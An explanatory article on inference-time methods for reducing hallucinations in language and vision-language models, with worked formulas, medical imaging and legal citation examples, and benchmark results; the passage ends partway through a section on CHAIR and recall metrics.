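# Limits of inference-time hallucination mitigation in medicine, law and autonomous decisions

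## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean to reduce one at inference time?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement from a model that is false or not supported by the image or source it is based on. Both language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, produce hallucinations. Developers can reduce them during training by changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Inference-time mitigation reduces hallucinations while the model is answering, without changing the weights. Mitigation matters most in fields such as medicine and law, where people act on individual answers and a wrong one can do serious harm.

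*VGS-Decoding* (Kolli, Dukre and colleagues, 2026) describes how a VLM asked to locate an abnormality on the right side of a chest X-ray may answer "left" because that word often accompanied the finding in its training data. Real assistants also get the side wrong. In *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025) gave six assistants an X-ray with a large amount of fluid around both lungs. Two described it correctly. Copilot and Perplexity reported fluid on the left only, Grok 3 on the right only, and Claude Sonnet 4 reported none. Someone reading the answers without the X-ray could not have told which were correct, though a test of six assistants on one image is too small to give an error rate.

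The legal counterpart is citing a real case for a claim it does not support. *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), an article on the legal technology news site LawNext, discusses a Lexis research tool's answer about the standard of review in abortion cases. The tool cited a real case that no court had overturned. The article uses the answer to show how broadly the Stanford researchers defined hallucination. Their definition covered any response that "falsely asserts that a source supports a statement", as well as plain falsehoods.

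### How a model gets from an image to a sentence

A VLM typically consists of a vision encoder, a connection layer and a language model (*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In the common design, the encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connection layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, which are the words and word fragments it reads and writes. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence.

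It then writes its answer one token at a time. At step $t$ it computes a score $z_t(w)$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y_t = w \mid V, Q, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_t(w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_t(w')}}$$

Here $V$ is the image, $Q$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the text the model has written so far. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose the next token, takes the most probable one. Some systems instead draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. This process, called next-word prediction, generates the entire answer.

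Suppose the text so far reads "The fluid is on the" and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "left", and the finished sentence doesn't show that the two probabilities were close. The model then generates the rest of the answer based on that word. *Can We Trust AI Doctors?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical hallucination, notes that one wrong token can often set off a chain of later errors.

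No step in the loop checks a statement against the world, and training does not fully make up for this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model learns to predict text from huge numbers of fluent examples, none of them labelled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has not learned the date can still write a plausible one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

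A vision-language model (VLM) also has a language prior, meaning what it expects from text patterns alone, and sometimes it answers from that prior instead of the image. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen et al., 2025) tested for this by randomly rotating or flipping slices from abdominal CT scans and asking four VLMs questions such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. The prompt instructed the models to rely on the image and not on anatomy. All four scored about 50%, which is chance level.

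GPT-4o's answers to the left/right questions matched the image 50.6% of the time, but they matched standard human anatomy 75.7% of the time. Wolf and colleagues then put lettered markers on the organs. GPT-4o scored about 60% when the question gave both the organ names and the letters, and above 85% when it gave only the letters ("Is the letter A below the letter B?"). So the model could read positions off these scans reasonably well, and the organ names seem to have biased it toward the textbook answer. Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, showed a weaker version of the same effect. The other two models struggled even with markers on a blank background, so their failures probably have a different cause. All four models are now old, and current ones may well do better on this test, but it is still an unusually clear example of a language prior.

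### What a statement has to agree with

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways, mostly because they judge truth by different standards. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes's home at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would mark it correct.

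Their solution is to make evaluators name the reference first. Split the answer $y$ to an input $x$ into its individual claims $C(y)$. Choose a reference world $W$ (an image, a document, the facts at large) and a policy $P$ for what happens when sources conflict. The answer is a hallucination if at least one claim comes out false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

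The function $T$ can also return "unknown", and Liu and colleagues do not automatically treat an unknown claim as a hallucination. That is too lenient for medicine and law. A radiology report that mentions a nodule nobody can find in the image is defective even if the patient turns out to have one. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, gives an example in which the true answer differs from the supported one. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and the question asks who holds it today. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but wrong, while supplying the new name from memory is right but unsupported by the passage. A lawyer who has to show a court where a statement comes from needs both truth and support, so the definition at the start covers both.

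Support is also easy to fake by accident. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, had 16 AI systems audit hospital records against clinical policies and cite the policy passages they relied on. Between 95% and 100% of the citations pointed to a real passage. The passage supported the claim attached to it only 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the system. (Another AI model judged the support, and it was sometimes too strict, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.)

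*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) extends the requirement to whether an authority justifies a proposition for the relevant court, date and type of case. In its example, an answer cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day limit. The rule is real and on topic, but the answer is too broad because a longer limit applies when the United States is a party.

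Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that vendors' marketing for legal research tools often left "hallucination" undefined. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* observes that a citation can be "hallucination-free" in the narrowest sense merely because the cited source exists.

### Omissions and reasoning errors

An omission is a finding, rule or authority that a correct answer needs and the model leaves out. Some researchers count omissions as hallucinations. Zhu and colleagues do so because they consider a missed diagnosis as much a clinical risk as a wrong one. That is a fair point about risk, but including omissions makes hallucination counts hard to interpret. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of six models on chest X-rays, counted 44,888 hallucinations, of which 50.3% were fabrications and 30.2% were omissions. Without the omissions, the total drops to about 31,300,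 even though the models' behavior is the same. Including omissions can also change how models rank. Of the five models that received the full analysis, BiomedCLIP fabricated the least, but omissions made up 57.6% of its errors.

Keeping two counts is useful in practice because a system can lower its hallucination rate by saying less. Huang warns that shorter image descriptions may contain fewer invented objects just because they leave out useful objects, and recommends reporting length and supported content next to the hallucination score.

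A model hallucinates when it reports a blood result that is missing from the patient's record. If it reads the patient's temperature and blood results correctly but applies the wrong cut-off for sepsis, it has made a reasoning error, because it started from correct facts and went wrong afterwards. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line for AI agents, which are systems that act through software. They count clicking a button that does not exist as a hallucination, and choosing a poor plan from an accurate picture of the page as a planning error.

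Hallucination and bad reasoning overlap, since bad reasoning also tends to produce false statements, but the distinction still affects the choice of remedy. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of AI-written audit reports for CliniCARE-Bench attributed 38% of the errors they tagged to misapplied criteria and 24% to missed evidence. Supplying more documents may not fix misapplied criteria. When Chatrath and colleagues withheld the policy documents from five systems, accuracy rose for two, fell for two and stayed level for one, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

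### Why deployers prefer to leave the model alone

Training-time remedies change the model's weights, for instance by training it further on carefully chosen examples. They can alter the model's behavior more fundamentally than anything done after training, but they usually need specially constructed data and a lot of computing power. Medical data are particularly scarce, partly because of privacy rules. A hospital or law firm that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot retrain it.

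Inference-time methods avoid most of this. They need no retraining and often no labelled data, and a deployer (the hospital, law firm, company or agency that puts a model to use) can add at least some of them to a model it has bought. There are five main families:

- Decoding methods change how the system picks each word, often by comparing the model's normal predictions with those it makes from a degraded input or an earlier layer.
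- Attention and activation methods adjust the model's internal calculations as they run, for example to give the image more influence.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents first and has the model answer from them.
- Self-checking methods have the model go back over its draft and correct claims that fail the check.
- Uncertainty detection estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, so that the system can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer and passes the case to a person.

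How many of these methods a deployer can use depends on how much of the model the vendor exposes. According to Huang, retrieval, self-checking and abstention can work through an ordinary text interface. Decoding methods generally need the model's word scores, and activation methods need access to its internals, which in practice means a model whose weights the deployer can run. "No labelled data" also needs a qualification, because 12 of the 44 core studies that Huang classified needed a set of examples to choose a setting or estimate a correction. The other 32 used existing components directly. The methods can also add to response time, and the one Kolli and colleagues propose roughly doubles it.

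### A lower average and a dependable answer

Developers usually report the benefit of these methods as a percentage reduction in hallucinations on a test set. An answer is dependable if a user can act on it, either because it is right or because the system has flagged it as doubtful. A method can lower the average rate of hallucination without making individual answers dependable, and this causes most of the difficulty in medicine, law and autonomous decisions.

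OpenAI's own figures show the difference. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered almost everything and got 75% of all questions wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong, a drop of about two-thirds. It was no more knowledgeable (22% right, against 24%), but it declined to answer 52% of the questions. Huang gives the arithmetic for such cases. If $C$ is coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and $R_{\text{sel}}$ is the error rate among those answers, then the error rate over all questions is

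$$R_{\text{joint}} = C \times R_{\text{sel}}$$

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, $C$ is 0.48 and $R_{\text{joint}}$ is 0.26, so $R_{\text{sel}}$ is about 0.54. For o4-mini it is about 0.76. Abstaining helped, but an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini was still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. SimpleQA is a hard test and both models are old, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages in a clinic, but $R_{\text{joint}}$ and $R_{\text{sel}}$ will differ wherever a system abstains.

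Asking a system the same question again is of limited help in catching errors. Chatrath and colleagues ran several systems three times on 148 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 72.7% correct, but it was right all three times on only 64.2% of cases. On another 15.5% it gave the same wrong verdict three times, so when its three verdicts agreed, they were wrong about one time in five.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they also measure the agent's consistency, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how bad its failures are. To measure consistency, they run each task repeatedly, take the success rate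 $\hat{p}$, and compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time, so a high score does not imply correctness. Across 15 models, they find that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

Average error rates also don't show which patients the errors affect. In HalluCXR, the models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones, including 75% of fractures. The CT experiment suggests a similar problem. A VLM that answers from textbook anatomy will be right about most patients because their organs are in the usual places. Wolf and colleagues list the exceptions: people born with mirrored organs, people with surgically altered anatomy, and people with an organ displaced by a tumor. A method could improve the average considerably and still leave the model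 wrong about these patients.

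## How do the main inference-time methods work?

Most decoding, attention and activation methods are designed to weaken the language prior. Retrieval, self-checking and uncertainty detection mostly change the model's input or examine its output, rather than altering its internal computation.

### Contrasting the image with a noisy copy

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave vision-language models a picture of a black banana among other fruit and gradually added random noise to it. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the probabilities of "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas in text, rose. Noise also made the models invent more objects of the kinds common in training images.

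A noisy picture therefore gives a rough reading of what the model would write out of habit. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts that reading. At each step the system runs the model twice with the same question and the same text so far, once on the original image $V$ and once on a noised copy $V'$. It then combines the two scores for each word $w$:

$$s(w) = (1+a)\, z(w \mid V) - a\, z(w \mid V')$$

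The system converts the new scores into probabilities as usual. Setting $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding, and Leng and colleagues used $a = 1$. Because the scores are log probabilities up to a constant, $a = 1$ amounts to dividing the square of a word's original probability by its probability under noise, $P_{\text{orig}}^2 / P_{\text{dist}}$.

Dividing by very small numbers is risky. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 with the original image and 0.000001 with the noisy one. Its weight is 1, which beats the weight of 0.5 for a sensible word that had a probability of 0.5 in both runs. The noisy run also still favors correct grammar and common sense, and the subtraction penalizes those too. VCD therefore has a plausibility cut-off, which discards any word that the model considered unlikely in the first place. A word stays in the running only if

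$$P_{\text{orig}}(w) \ge \beta \, \max_{w'} P_{\text{orig}}(w')$$

With the usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$ and a top word at 0.50, every word below 0.05 is out.

The cut-off also limits what VCD can correct. Once the top word's probability passes about 0.91, no other word can reach a tenth of it, so only one candidate is left. This safeguards easy decisions, as Leng and colleagues say, but it also lets through any hallucinated word with a probability that high.

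Later medical variants use other comparisons. Adding noise to the whole image is imprecise when the question concerns one small area. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (Lu, Dukre and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to outline up to 16 anatomical regions. The method obscures each region in turn and measures how much the probability of the vision-language model's draft answer falls. It then picks a small region with a large effect and contrasts the model's run on the full image with a run in which the model mostly ignores that region.

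*CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate chest X-ray classifier. The method puts the findings the classifier detects into the prompt, and uses its confidence in each finding to raise or lower the scores of related words. This brings in new information about the image, along with any mistakes the classifier makes.

### A worked example with VGS-Decoding

VGS-Decoding, which Kolli and colleagues designed for medical questions, also runs the model on an original and a noised image. It compares the probabilities directly, using a visual grounding score for each word:

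$$\text{VGS}(w) = \frac{P_{\text{orig}}(w) - P_{\text{dist}}(w)}{P_{\text{orig}}(w) + P_{\text{dist}}(w)}$$

The score lies between −1 and +1. It is positive when noise makes the word less likely, which suggests that the word depended on the image, and negative when noise makes the word more likely. Words such as "the" score close to zero. The system then reweights each word:

$$\text{weight}(w) = P_{\text{orig}}(w) \times \max\big(1 + a \cdot \text{VGS}(w),\ d\big)$$

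Here $a$ sets the strength of the correction (1 by default), and $d$ is a floor of 0.01 that keeps the multiplier from reaching zero. The model outputs the word with the largest weight.

Suppose a model is describing a chest X-ray and has written "The abnormality is on the". With $a = 1$, the calculation might look like this:

| Word | $P_{\text{orig}}$ | $P_{\text{dist}}$ | VGS | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
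| left | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| right | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.33 | 0.53 |

Greedy decoding would write "left". VGS-Decoding writes "right", because "right" lost half its probability when the image got worse while "left" gained.

The method switches the answer from "left" to "right" by the same arithmetic whichever side the abnormality is on, so it corrects an error caused by the language prior if the abnormality is on the right and introduces an error if it is on the left. VGS measures how strongly the image affects a word, not whether the model has read the image correctly. For example, a skin fold on the right side of a chest X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. A model that makes this mistake favors "right" because of the image, so "right" will look well grounded if the noise hides the fold.

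The method doesn't change the answer when the noise barely changes the probabilities. If $P_{\text{dist}}$ is 0.51 for "left" and 0.39 for "right", the weights are about 0.495 and 0.405, so the answer stays "left", which is fine if "left" is correct. But a model that has ignored the image also produces nearly identical probabilities in the two runs, so the method has the least effect where correction is most needed.

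With $a = 1$, the VGS weight simplifies to $2P_{\text{orig}}^2 / (P_{\text{orig}} + P_{\text{dist}})$, so a word's weight can at most double, whereas VCD's ratio has no upper limit. With the numbers in the table, the ratio of "right" to "left" is 1.17 to 1 under VGS-Decoding and would be 1.92 to 1 under VCD. Kolli and colleagues argue that aggressive correction can do harm in medicine, where answers are short and depend on exact terms.

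### Contrasting late layers with early ones

In a text-only model, developers can compare predictions from different layers instead of degrading an image. Each token passes through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023), and the model normally computes its word probabilities from the last one. Developers can also compute them from an earlier layer to see what the model would have written had it stopped there. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in later layers.

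DoLa rewards words that gain probability late. It scores each word by

$$F(w) = \log \frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}$$

where $q_N$ is the probability from the final layer and $q_M$ the probability from an earlier layer $M$. At each step, DoLa chooses as $M$ the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one part of the stack, and the developer usually picks that part by testing on a set of questions with known answers. DoLa also applies the same 10% cut-off as VCD. The cut-off matters a lot here, because the ratio ignores how likely a word was to begin with. A word that rises from 0.01 to 0.06 beats a word that both layers put at 0.50.

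Chuang and colleagues support the idea with an example in which a model answers a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The model's predictions were still changing in the last few layers when it wrote "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but they had stopped changing by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the" and for words copied from the question.

DoLa brings out knowledge that the model already has. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed, a LLaMA model answered July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training, and it can make an answer worse. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the same model had no comment, but with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide. In a VLM, DoLa favors whatever the late layers add, whether that comes from the picture or from memory.

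### Penalties and rollback in OPERA

Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *OPERA* that hallucinations in long image descriptions often start within ten tokens of a point where the model's attention concentrates on one token that carries little meaning, such as a full stop. They suggest that the model uses such tokens as summaries of the text so far. A single token cannot hold everything in the picture, so the words that follow depend more on the text and less on the image. A sentence about a road may then lead to one about cars, even if the road is empty.

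OPERA checks for this pattern as the model writes. It takes a window of recently generated tokens, leaving out the image and the prompt, and multiplies the attention weights by 50. For each token in the window, it then multiplies together the weights that the later tokens placed on it. The scaling pushes strong weights above 1 and leaves weak ones below 1, so the product grows quickly for a token that keeps attracting attention and shrinks toward zero for the others. OPERA subtracts the largest product, $\varphi$, from the score:

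$$s(w) = z(w) - a\,\varphi$$

This happens within beam search, which keeps several drafts going at once (five in OPERA's case) and outputs the one with the best total score. Drafts that show the pattern build up penalties, so they are less likely to be chosen.

The pattern becomes visible only several tokens after it begins, and by then all five drafts may contain the hallucination. OPERA therefore has a rollback rule. If the largest product falls on the same token at least 15 times in the recent window, the system returns to that token and chooses a different next word. After five rollbacks to the same token, it goes back one token further.

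This works only if the answer is long enough for the pattern to form. Huang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a brief reply such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image" may not show it. Many medical questions have answers about that short.

### Changing attention and activations

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, took descriptions in which three VLMs had invented an object. They removed the image and had the models continue from the text leading up to the invented object. In a substantial share of cases, the model named the same object again.

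Their method, PAI, gives the image more weight by editing attention directly. The model first computes a raw attention score $A_j$ for each token $j$ and then converts these scores into weights. Before the conversion, PAI raises the score of every image token:

$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + a\,|A_j|$$

With $a = 0.5$, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −1. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a rise of one point makes an image token count about 2.7 times as much relative to the text. PAI also runs the model a second time without the image and subtracts a little of that prediction:

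$$P_{\text{new}} = 1.1\,P(\text{with image}) - 0.1\,P(\text{without image})$$

This step resembles VCD, except that it removes the image instead of blurring it. More attention to the image does not always help, though. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) finds that models also hallucinate when they focus too heavily on the image, and proposes balancing attention between image and text.

Activation steering changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A developer works out a direction $v$ that separates better-grounded answers from hallucinated ones and adds a multiple of it at each layer $\ell$:

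$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \lambda\, v_{\ell}$$

*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTI, a method that computes such directions in advance. Adding mild noise to a picture should not change a vision encoder's features, but about 15% of them varied a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination. Doing that for every new picture would be slow, so VTI estimates the effect of averaging once, from 50 example images, and stores it as a direction. It computes a second direction from 50 pairs of captions, each with an accurate caption and a version to which a GPT model had added hallucinations. When a user asks a question, the system only has to add the stored directions to the model's internal activations.

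Constant steering applies the same push to every token. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image changed the probability of each token in a model's answers. For most tokens it made almost no difference, and a small fraction accounted for much of the effect. Constant steering therefore disturbs many tokens that needed no correction. Their alternative adjusts $\lambda$ at every step according to how much the predictions with and without the image differ. This is more precise but slower than constant steering, because the model has to make both predictions.

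Steering can also change the style of an answer. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that VTI affects how readily the model ends its answer, and that another steering method, Nullu, changes how often it uses particular words. Some of the measured benefit of steering could therefore come from shorter descriptions, which give the model fewer chances to invent objects.

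### Giving the model documents to read

The deployer of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them, often by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system finds the passages that match it best, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. According to the clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this reduces unsupported claims, shows users where a statement came from, and makes it easier for the model to refuse when the sources contain no answer.

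The model still writes its answer by predicting the next word, so it can misread or ignore a passage. The answer also depends on what the search retrieves. The 30-day limit for appeals mentioned earlier is in one subparagraph of the federal rule, and the 60-day limit for cases involving the United States is in the next. If the system stores these as separate passages and retrieves only the first, the model can copy its source accurately and still give a government litigant the wrong deadline.

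For images, retrieval helps with only part of the problem, because a guideline can describe how to treat a collapsed lung but can't show whether the patient in the image has one. Zhang, Meng and colleagues add that a good document collection is hard to build in radiology departments with few resources, and that retrieval can raise privacy concerns.

### Checking the draft

The best-known self-checking method is Chain-of-Verification, from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). It uses the same model throughout, with a different prompt for each of four steps:

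1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and lists questions that would expose mistakes.
3. It answers those questions and compares the results with the draft.
4. It writes a final answer that takes any inconsistencies into account.

Suppose a draft memo states that the Ninth Circuit decided a case in 2015. The verification questions would be "Which court decided the case?" and "When was it decided?" In the "factored" version of step 3, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't include the draft, so it can't copy any mistake in the draft.

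A model that checks its own answer can repeat the same mistake because it draws on the same memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers without outside data, and it combines the check with retrieval to address this. For a legal citation, looking the case up in a database is a better test than asking the model about it twice.

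Claims about an image are harder to check because there is usually no database entry for the picture. *Toward More Reliable Multimodal Systems* (Wan, 2025) describes a workaround called DeGF. An image generator draws a picture from the model's answer, and the system uses this picture to confirm or revise the answer. An invented object should show up as a difference between the generated picture and the original. This probably suits everyday scenes better than X-rays, where the generator would have to draw subtle findings accurately.

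### Measuring disagreement between answers

Semantic entropy detects doubtful answers and leaves them uncorrected. It comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The system asks the same question several times, choosing words at random instead of greedily so that the answers can differ. It then groups the answers by meaning. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, do this with a separate language model that judges whether one statement implies another, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "On the left" and "left-sided" therefore count as one answer. Finally, the system adds up the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$ and computes

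$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

If all ten answers in a sample mean "left", the entropy is 0. If nine mean "left" and one means "right", it is about 0.33 (counting every answer equally), and an even split gives 0.69. The system abstains when the entropy exceeds a threshold the deployer sets.

Sampling recovers information that greedy decoding discards. In the earlier example, where "left" had a probability of 0.52 and "right" 0.45, ten random samples would split about evenly between the two.

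Farquhar and colleagues say the method targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model is likely to answer differently the next time. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of 0, so the method does not detect the error. Liao and colleagues consider this a serious problem for medical VLMs, because a strong language prior can make them confidently wrong.

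Their solution borrows from contrastive decoding. They sample answers for the original image and for a distorted copy, then compute the entropy after exaggerating the difference between the two sets. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, give the formula for an earlier version of this measure, called VASE:

$$\text{VASE} = SE\big(\text{softmax}(s_{\text{clean}} + a\,(s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}))\big)$$

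Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{noisy}}$ are the shares of each meaning with the original and the distorted image. For a full radiology report, Liao and colleagues split the text into individual claims, write a question for each, and test each one separately. A doctor can then see which sentence is doubtful, instead of one score for the whole report.

### Cost and access

A forward pass is one run of the model to score the next token, so an ordinary answer of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes. The table gives rough totals for an answer of that length. Passes do not all take the same time, and a system can run some of them in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the total computation.

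| Method | Forward passes for a 100-token answer | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | Text only |
| DoLa | 100, taking 1–8% longer | Open weights |
| Activation steering (VTI) | 100, after a one-time setup | Open weights |
| VCD and VGS-Decoding | 200 | Token probabilities at every step and control over the next word |
| PAI | 200 | Open weights |
| OPERA | 500 or more, plus rollbacks | Open weights |
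| RAG | 100 with a longer prompt, plus a search | Text only |
| Chain-of-Verification | Several hundred, depending on the number of questions | Text only |
| Semantic entropy with 10 samples | About 1,100, plus comparisons of meaning | Token probabilities, or text only if the system counts answers |

Several developers have tried to avoid the second pass in contrastive decoding. *Med-VCD* (Mahdavi, Khodakaramimaghsoud and colleagues, 2025) hides some image tokens at random and sends the result straight to the model's output layer, skipping the compute-heavy layers in between. Lu and colleagues report that their region-based method takes about as long as DoLa, but they outline the regions in advance, and each step still processes two versions of the input.

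Sampling often takes less computation than the table suggests, because many medical questions have answers of only a few words. Gautam and colleagues found that about 10 to 15 samples work well. VASE also needs answers for distorted images, so 10 samples for each kind of image plus the original answer make 21 answers. Comparing every pair in both directions then takes 420 judgments. An alternative from Gautam and colleagues needs less computation because it converts each answer into a list of numbers once and groups the answers whose numbers are similar. Checking a report claim by claim takes much more computation. For ten claims, with ten samples per claim from the original image and ten from the distorted one, the model writes 200 short answers.

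Access to the model often limits the use of these methods more than cost does. VCD and VGS-Decoding can work without open weights, but not through a service that returns only finished answers. Even if the service reports the probabilities of the most likely words, the customer must also be able to choose each word and have the model continue from it. The vendor of a closed model could build any of these methods into its product, and customers might not know.

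A customer with text-only access can use RAG and Chain-of-Verification, and can ask a question several times and compare the answers. RadFlag, one of the measures in HEDGE, is the share of sampled answers that differ in meaning from the original answer. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler check, which looks for words in the answer that are rare in the other samples. This check is quick but can miss a direct contradiction, because a word such as "fluid" is common both in answers that report fluid and in answers that rule it out.

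The customer can also crudely approximate the visual contrast by sending the model a badly degraded copy of the image. If the model still describes the same small nodule in the same place when the nodule is no longer visible, the description probably didn't come from the image. If the answer changes, the image had some influence, but the model may still have misread it.

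## How much do these methods help on medical images?

Inference-time methods have brought small and uneven gains on medical images. The same method can help one model and harm another, and a method that improves answers about an X-ray can worsen answers that depend on the patient's history. Most tests use small or older open models, because most of the methods need a level of access that outsiders don't have to commercial models. Some of the gains may also have little to do with better use of the image.

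### Misread images, missing knowledge and ignored context

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedHEval*, tested 11 models on 15,976 questions. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions from radiology reports, patient records and existing question sets. The benchmark sorts hallucinations by three causes:

- Misread image: one model's report on a chest X-ray included an enlarged spleen that wasn't in the picture.
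- Missing knowledge: a model correctly described lung consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid) but listed asthma among its causes.
- Ignored patient context: a question mentioned a patient's history of pneumonia and a cloudy area on the X-ray, and asked whether the lungs could be causing the fever. The model answered no.

Chang and colleagues then applied seven mitigation methods to LLaVA-Med, an open medical model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and to three related models. The methods were VCD, DoLa, OPERA, PAI, M3ID, AVISC and DAMRO. M3ID is another way to reduce reliance on text, while AVISC and DAMRO correct for image patches that attract too much attention.

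On 5,587 questions about chest X-rays, LLaVA-Med got 69.8% right with no mitigation. OPERA did best, at 73.2%, which eliminated about one in nine of the model's errors. PAI reached 72.6% and DoLa 72.3%, while VCD made no real difference. On a more varied set that included CT and MRI scans, LLaVA-Med started at 49.9% and no method got it above 50.7%. GPT-4o scored 79.4% and 74.1% on the two sets with no mitigation, so switching to a better model helped far more than any of the seven methods.

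OPERA's lead is a little surprising, because its penalty needs a long answer to build up and these questions have short ones. Some of the gain may come from OPERA's use of beam search. In *CMID*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that beam search alone raised a later version, LLaVA-Med 1.5, from 62.9% to 65.1% on the yes/no questions in VQA-RAD, a common radiology test. MedHEval's results tables have no separate row for beam search.

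The methods helped less with errors caused by missing knowledge. On closed questions about diagnosis (yes/no or multiple choice), only OPERA improved both versions of LLaVA-Med. On open questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 5. LLaVA-Med alone averaged 1.92. PAI lowered that to 1.76 and DoLa to 1.84, but the other five methods raised it. None of the seven methods can add medical facts the model never learned, so large gains would have been surprising.

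All seven methods lowered LLaVA-Med's score on the 2,000 questions about patient context. This may be partly because contrastive methods such as VCD raise the probability of words that become less likely when the image is degraded. If the model chose a word because of the patient's history, degrading the image changes little, so the word gets no boost. This can't fully explain the drop, because DoLa and OPERA also lowered the score and don't use a degraded image. OPERA, PAI and DoLa slightly improved LLaVA-Med 1.5.

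Adding more context to the prompt can also make a model's reports less accurate. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the classifier-based method CCD, gave LLaVA-Med 1.5 the background sections of real radiology reports, which sometimes mentioned earlier scans or a side view that the model didn't have. They scored the model's reports with F1, which is out of 100 and falls when a report invents or omits a finding. With all the background sections in the prompt, F1 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) fell from 43.1 to 22.2, although F1 for fluid in the lungs rose from 11.6 to 19.2.

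### Inventing less by reporting less

Chang and colleagues also had the models write reports on 490 chest X-rays. If $G$ is the set of findings in the model's report and $S$ is the set in the radiologist's report, then

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{|G \setminus S|}{|G|} \qquad\qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

CHAIR is the share of the model's findings that are absent from the radiologist's report and so may be invented. Recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the model reported.

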